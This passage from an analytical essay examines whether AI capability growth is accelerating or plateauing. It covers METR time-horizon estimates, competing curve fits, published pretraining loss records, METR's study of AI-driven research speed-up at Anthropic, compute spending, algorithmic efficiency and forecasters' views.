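The estimate for Opus 4.6 shows how uncertain a single horizon can be. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) recalculated the figure as if the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this assumed better performance than the model actually achieved, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because a few failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and pushed its 50% point towards longer tasks. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the estimate to about seven hours.

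The human times are uncertain too. People had completed only five of the 31 tasks in the enlarged suite that were supposed to take eight hours or more, and METR estimated how long the others would take. The longest estimates are probably too high on average, because the largest values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. METR's rough correction lowers the horizons of the best models by about 30%, and METR could not rule out a reduction of 60%. A 60% reduction, with no other correction, would still leave Opus 4.6 with a horizon of nearly five hours.

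These errors matter less for the doubling time if they affect all models similarly. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through METR's whole calculation. A systematic timing error could change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler did not test whether METR gave harder tasks to faster people, which could make the slope itself wrong. In an earlier note, METR raised a similar concern that systematic errors in the lengths of long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

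Equal multiples of time may also not represent equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for 26 models. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed again for longer ones. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

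The trend remains despite that finding. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' estimated ability without converting it to human time, the rescaled points almost coincided with METR's. They do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that longer tasks may include another flat or steep stretch, which could make the horizon grow faster or slower without any matching change in the models.

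### Curves that fit equally well

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses the results up to GPT-5.2 with a Bayesian model, which estimates task difficulty and the models' ability together. It describes ability over time with four different curves. Ability here is on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means exponential growth in the horizon, and the saturating curve is an S-curve with a ceiling on ability. All four fit about equally well, including in a check of how well they predict results left out of the fit, but their forecasts differ:

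| Ability over time | One-month horizon, mean date | 125-year horizon, mean date |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic, accelerating | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The power law could have shown growth slower or faster than exponential, and the data favoured growth at least as fast as exponential. That counts against a gradual slowdown already under way, but not against a ceiling further ahead. METR says it does not fit S-curves because small changes in early data produce very different ceilings.

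Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight curves to each of four measures, using only the data up to a given date, and checked how well each curve predicted later results, mainly over the next six months. It then moved the date forward and repeated the test. This is a fairer comparison than scoring curves on the data used to fit them.

Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines fitted each of these best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the first rising about two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because developers have not concentrated their RL training on such restricted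 conditions, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change.

None of the eight curves could level off at a ceiling, so the study cannot be used to judge whether a plateau is more likely than continued growth. A slowdown could have shown up as a flatter line for reasoning models, but that line was steeper than the other. The three accelerating measures all focus on programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes RL easiest, so the result may not extend to other work.

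### AI 2027's faster-than-exponential curve

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is at the opposite extreme from Ge and colleagues. Its curve for the time horizon is superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. The AI Futures Project, the team behind the scenario, has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The theoretical argument for this curve is that an AI able to do everything people can do would have no longest task, so its horizon would be infinite. An ordinary exponential never reaches infinity, so growth would have to speed up at some point.

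The forecast's main weakness is that it depends on how quickly the doublings shorten, and there is little data on that. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The doublings then add up to 40 months, after which the horizon is infinite. If each takes only 5% less, the total is 80 months. According to the earlier METR note, varying this one parameter in the AI Futures Project's model shifts the predicted arrival of an automated programmer between 2028 and 2050.

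Early results fell short of the curve. A commenter in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) read the scenario's graph as showing an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5, released that August, reached 25 minutes, and Opus 4.6 reached only about an hour in early 2026. On another measure, the scenario's timeline was too slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, roughly a factor of two, came several months ahead of that timeline. The horizon shortfall is therefore evidence against that particular curve, but not that progress was levelling off.

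### Lindy's law and the 2024 break

If the data cannot identify the curve, one can still ask how long a trend of this age usually lasts. Lindy's law, Alexander's rule of thumb for such cases, assumes that we are observing the trend at a random point in its life. If it has lasted T years, the chance that it continues for at least t more is

T / (T + t)

Seven years of growth since 2019 give a 7/9 chance of two more, which leaves Alexander's 22% chance of an earlier end.

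But *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* defines the starting point as the last time the trend changed shape. By that definition, the starting point is the 2024 break in Epoch AI's results, and two years of growth since then give only a 2/4, or 50%, chance of two more.

But the rule does not predict whether growth will speed up or slow down. The 2024 break was an acceleration, and another would also end the current trend. The 50% therefore covers both faster and slower growth, so the chance of a plateau within two years is less than 50%.

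## Why progress sped up and what could slow it, late 2026

How long a trend lasts depends on its causes, which a curve fitted to past scores cannot show. In late 2026, evidence about those causes came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which published their models' pretraining losses, and from METR, which spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining how fast the company's research was moving.

### The loss records

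On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's record of log-perplexity for 13 base models (models after pretraining only), measured on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that the models had not seen. Log-perplexity, or loss, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). GPT-4's loss of about 0.91 means it typically gave the right token a probability of 40%, while GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 corresponds to 47%.

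Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, the sevenfold speed-up METR reported. Other ways of fitting the trend give speed-ups of four to ten times, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

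Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's record on 4 December. He also argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss alone is a poor basis for limits on AI development. The figures below come from two articles in Chinese outlets, *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (虎嗅网, Huxiu, 2026) and *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, Jiqizhixin, 2026).

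| OpenAI model | Loss | Anthropic model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | Claude 1 (March 2023) | 0.313 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 0.295 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet (June 2024 to February 2025) | 0.279 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 0.250 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 |

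The companies used different test text, so the trends in the two columns of losses can be compared, at least loosely, but not the values. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

Taken alone, Anthropic's released models show little speed-up. Their loss fell by 0.029 in the 14 months to April 2026, or about 0.025 a year. It fell by another 0.013 between then and Fable 5.2 that autumn, or about 0.03 a year at most. The steeper fall appears among the unreleased models, whose loss fell from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November. Those models also appear earlier on the chart than they would if Anthropic had dated them by release, which makes the end of the curve look steeper.

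Neither record looks like that of a method near its limit. OpenAI's progress had resumed by early 2026, so its flat years were not the top of an S-curve.

### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster

The break could be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has raised this possibility and that OpenAI concedes its test set is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is just as good. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the change would hide some of the progress made around 2024, but it would not explain a fall that began in 2026. Mowshowitz doubts that the whole pattern is an artefact.

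A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, brought together the results of two years of research. gw argues that the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research all at once and then used computing power it had been unable to use before. Outsiders usually estimate that a large training run takes three to four months, so there was time for another one in the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra.

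OpenAI's researchers also credit AI. Some who worked on the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra said a key insight came out of discussions with Codex, the company's programming agent. Another said one of their ideas worked only after Codex suggested a change. But AI is a poor explanation for the start of the break. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents could complete only 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and much of the research behind that spring's models must have been done earlier, with weaker agents. By October the agents could complete 46%, so AI could well have contributed to the later gains.

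Catching up therefore seems the best explanation for the sudden change at OpenAI. If so, progress should slow once the backlog runs out. At the recent pace, the loss would fall from the unreleased model's 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months, compared with almost a year and a half at the pace of 2022 to 2025. Pachocki expects that models might gain another set of transformative abilities somewhere between 0.70 and 0.68, though nobody knows what they would be.

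### Why capability scores show no matching break

If lower loss makes models more capable, a sevenfold speed-up should show up in other measures too. Yet the ECI and METR's capability index show no break in early 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation in a short research note on 5 December. According to Techkoll, they think models also differ in how well they use large numbers of output tokens, and that improving at this can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely moves. Both indices allow long answers, so they capture both kinds of progress.

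OpenAI's older models fit this account. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored only 137 on Anthropic's version of the ECI, called the AECI, while o3, with its RL training, scored 149. Similarly, three successive Sonnet models from Anthropic had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Capability could have risen steadily while its main source changed from pretraining to RL and then partly back. Stacked S-curves would look like this if we could see the individual curves. The METR researchers offer this as a hypothesis, and testing it would require a separate measure of how well each model uses extra tokens.

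### Is Anthropic improving its models twice as fast?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether AI is speeding up AI research. From August to October, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal benchmark scores, computing use and staffing. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

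Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential material, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check the benchmark trend but have to rely on METR's judgment for the 80% estimate.

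The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist gives a rival reading in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, based on splitting the ECI by company. The 2024 acceleration appears only in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models sped up in late 2025 instead, also by about a factor of two. On this reading, each company sped up once, rather than the whole frontier speeding up twice and reaching four times its pre-2024 pace. The simplest explanation might be that Anthropic started large-scale RL on reasoning later, in which case coding agents may have contributed little to its acceleration.

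The shape of the data gives this reading some support. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in scores as well as a steeper trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) refitted METR's chart of Anthropic's scores and found that a jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, matched the data quite well. METR says that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

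However, RL barely changes pretraining loss, so it can't explain the improvement in Anthropic's unreleased base models in the second half of 2026. Something else, either AI assistance or ordinary research, also contributed. A late switch to RL would speed up Anthropic's progress once, and that progress should slow as RL approaches its limits, whereas progress should keep speeding up as the models improve if AI is increasingly doing the research. The unreleased models rose from 175.8 on the AECI in August to 186.3 in November, well above Fable 5.2's 179.4, but three data points are too few to show whether the rate of progress is changing.

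### Compute and the money to buy it

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether electricity, chip production, training data or delays in moving information between chips would stop the largest training runs from growing about fourfold a year. Electricity was the tightest limit, but runs of about 2 × 10^29 operations, some 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, still looked feasible by 2030. Companies would have to be willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on them.

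By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. Bloomberg compiled the total, which includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Fortune put the combined 2026 capital budgets of the four largest spenders at up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. At that growth rate, their budgets would reach about $2.4 trillion a year in 2028.

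Existing profits can't pay for that. Alphabet and Meta already have negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more on operations and investment than they take in. Money for further growth has to come from borrowing, outside investors or new AI revenue. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But revenue started from a much smaller base than spending, and its average growth rate is rising partly because faster-growing Anthropic has become a larger share of the total.

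Investors who expect falling returns focus on how long the equipment will earn money. Michael Burry, who bet against the American housing market before 2008, argued in November 2025 that AI chips stay useful for only two or three years, while their owners write them off over five or six. If he is right, reported profits are too high, and a company must spend about twice as much each year as its accounts imply just to keep its capacity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a similar danger for companies ordering data centres in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They have to order a year or two ahead, and a company that orders for tenfold revenue growth can go bankrupt if that growth arrives a year late.

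A financial squeeze would suddenly slow the growth of compute, perhaps for years. Models would still improve, because compute is only one source of progress and a single training run needs less of it than most outsiders had assumed.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Kaplan writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That limit is about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4, which was released in 2023. If the largest training runs had grown fourfold a year since then, they would now use more than 10^27 operations.

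*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed to reach a given capability about sixfold each year. After two years at that rate, 10^26 operations would do what had previously taken 3.6 × 10^27. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one run, although compute remains perhaps the most important resource for research because experiments, synthetic data and RL all use it.

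Smaller companies have made large gains too. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the start-up Magic reports matching DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the compute, for around $500,000. It compared models by bits per byte, a version of the loss that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. The advantage was 48-fold on unseen code and 127-fold on mathematical reasoning.

Much of the progress seems to come from better training data. In an experiment, Patel and Han attributed a 12.0-fold gain in efficiency to data and a 3.7-fold gain to model changes. If the two multiply, data accounts for about two-thirds of the total on a logarithmic scale. This helps explain how pretraining could improve while new text was running short.

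Efficiency can't improve forever, since learning must take some minimum amount of computation. Nobody knows how far away that minimum is. Efficiency gains could slow sooner because they depend on growth in compute. Some algorithms show their advantage only in large models, and researchers would discover fewer of them if training runs stopped growing. A halt in spending would then slow both compute growth and efficiency gains, so forecasts that treat the two as independent are risky.

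### Research labour and the bottleneck argument

Research also needs people to think of experiments and write code, and AI can increasingly do that work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in the lines of code each engineer contributed per day by the second quarter of 2026, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. METR judged that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

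Economists who stress bottlenecks doubt that a flood of research labour would help for long. Charles Jones of Stanford compares production to a chain in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026): strengthening most of the links achieves little if a few stay weak. In AI research, the weak link could be compute for experiments. A standard economic formula shows what is at stake. Let R be research effort, L labour and E compute for experiments, with R, L and E all starting at 1:

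R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. The equal weights are only an illustration. When ρ is negative, even unlimited labour can't raise R beyond a ceiling unless E grows too.

| ρ | Highest possible R with E fixed at 1 | Labour needed for R = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.26 | Impossible |
| −1 | 2 | 9 times |
| −0.5 | 4 | About 4 times |

METR's central estimates attribute 80% of a doubling to AI, which implies that AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. If progress is proportional to research effort, ρ can't be as low as −3. Davidson (2026) reaches the same conclusion qualitatively in *Updates from METR report*, noting that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute. This counts against the extreme view that extra labour hardly helps unless compute also grows faster. An earlier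 version of the post attributed that view to some economists.

The result doesn't rule out a slightly higher ceiling. With ρ at −1, Anthropic would already be close to its maximum pace, and with ρ at −0.5 it could still double its pace. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how much extra labour AI has supplied, and counting lines of code is too crude a measure of that. Davidson considers limits at several times today's pace more plausible, and thinks it's still uncertain whether there will be an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Lorica, in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck for the next year. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of several specific bottlenecks. And if nostalgebraist is right that most of the speed-up came from RL, the 1.8 figure is too high and the case against a low ceiling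 is much weaker.

### What the forecasters expect

Amodei expects the inputs to last long enough. In the February interview, he said that the world was near "the end of the exponential", meaning that AI would soon reach the level of a country of geniuses in a data centre, probably within a few years, and not that progress would saturate. By November he was concerned that progress was too fast, and Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Such a delay would flatten a company's curve for reasons unrelated to a technical ceiling.

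Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has been more cautious. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he gave AGI about a 50% chance by the end of the decade and thought that one or two important ingredients might still be missing. He expected slower progress in the natural sciences than in programming and mathematics, because scientists have to run experiments to check an answer. He also considered it an open question whether AI could improve itself without human involvement.

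Dwarkesh Patel has moved a long way towards Amodei's view. His essay *Will Scaling Work?* (December 2023) set out a debate between a believer and a sceptic. His greatest worry was data, since models seemed to need about 100,000 times as much as existed. He gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would produce AGI by 2040, and 30% that the sceptic was right. In June 2025 he objected instead that models could not learn on the job as a human employee does, an ability he expected to take until about 2032.

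In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and solutions suddenly began arriving one after another when the loss reached about 0.76. Pachocki thinks a similar burst of results could come in deep learning research around 2027.

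The analogy is weakest for testing new methods, which is where the bottleneck argument is strongest. A program can check a proof with little compute, but a company has to train a large model to find out whether a new training method works at scale. The researcher Ege Erdil, who has long argued that algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, gave a slower forecast when he debated the question on Patel's podcast on 27 November. He put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Even that forecast requires AI to keep improving for years, so Erdil and Patel disagree about how quickly AI can speed up AI research, not about whether progress is about to stop.
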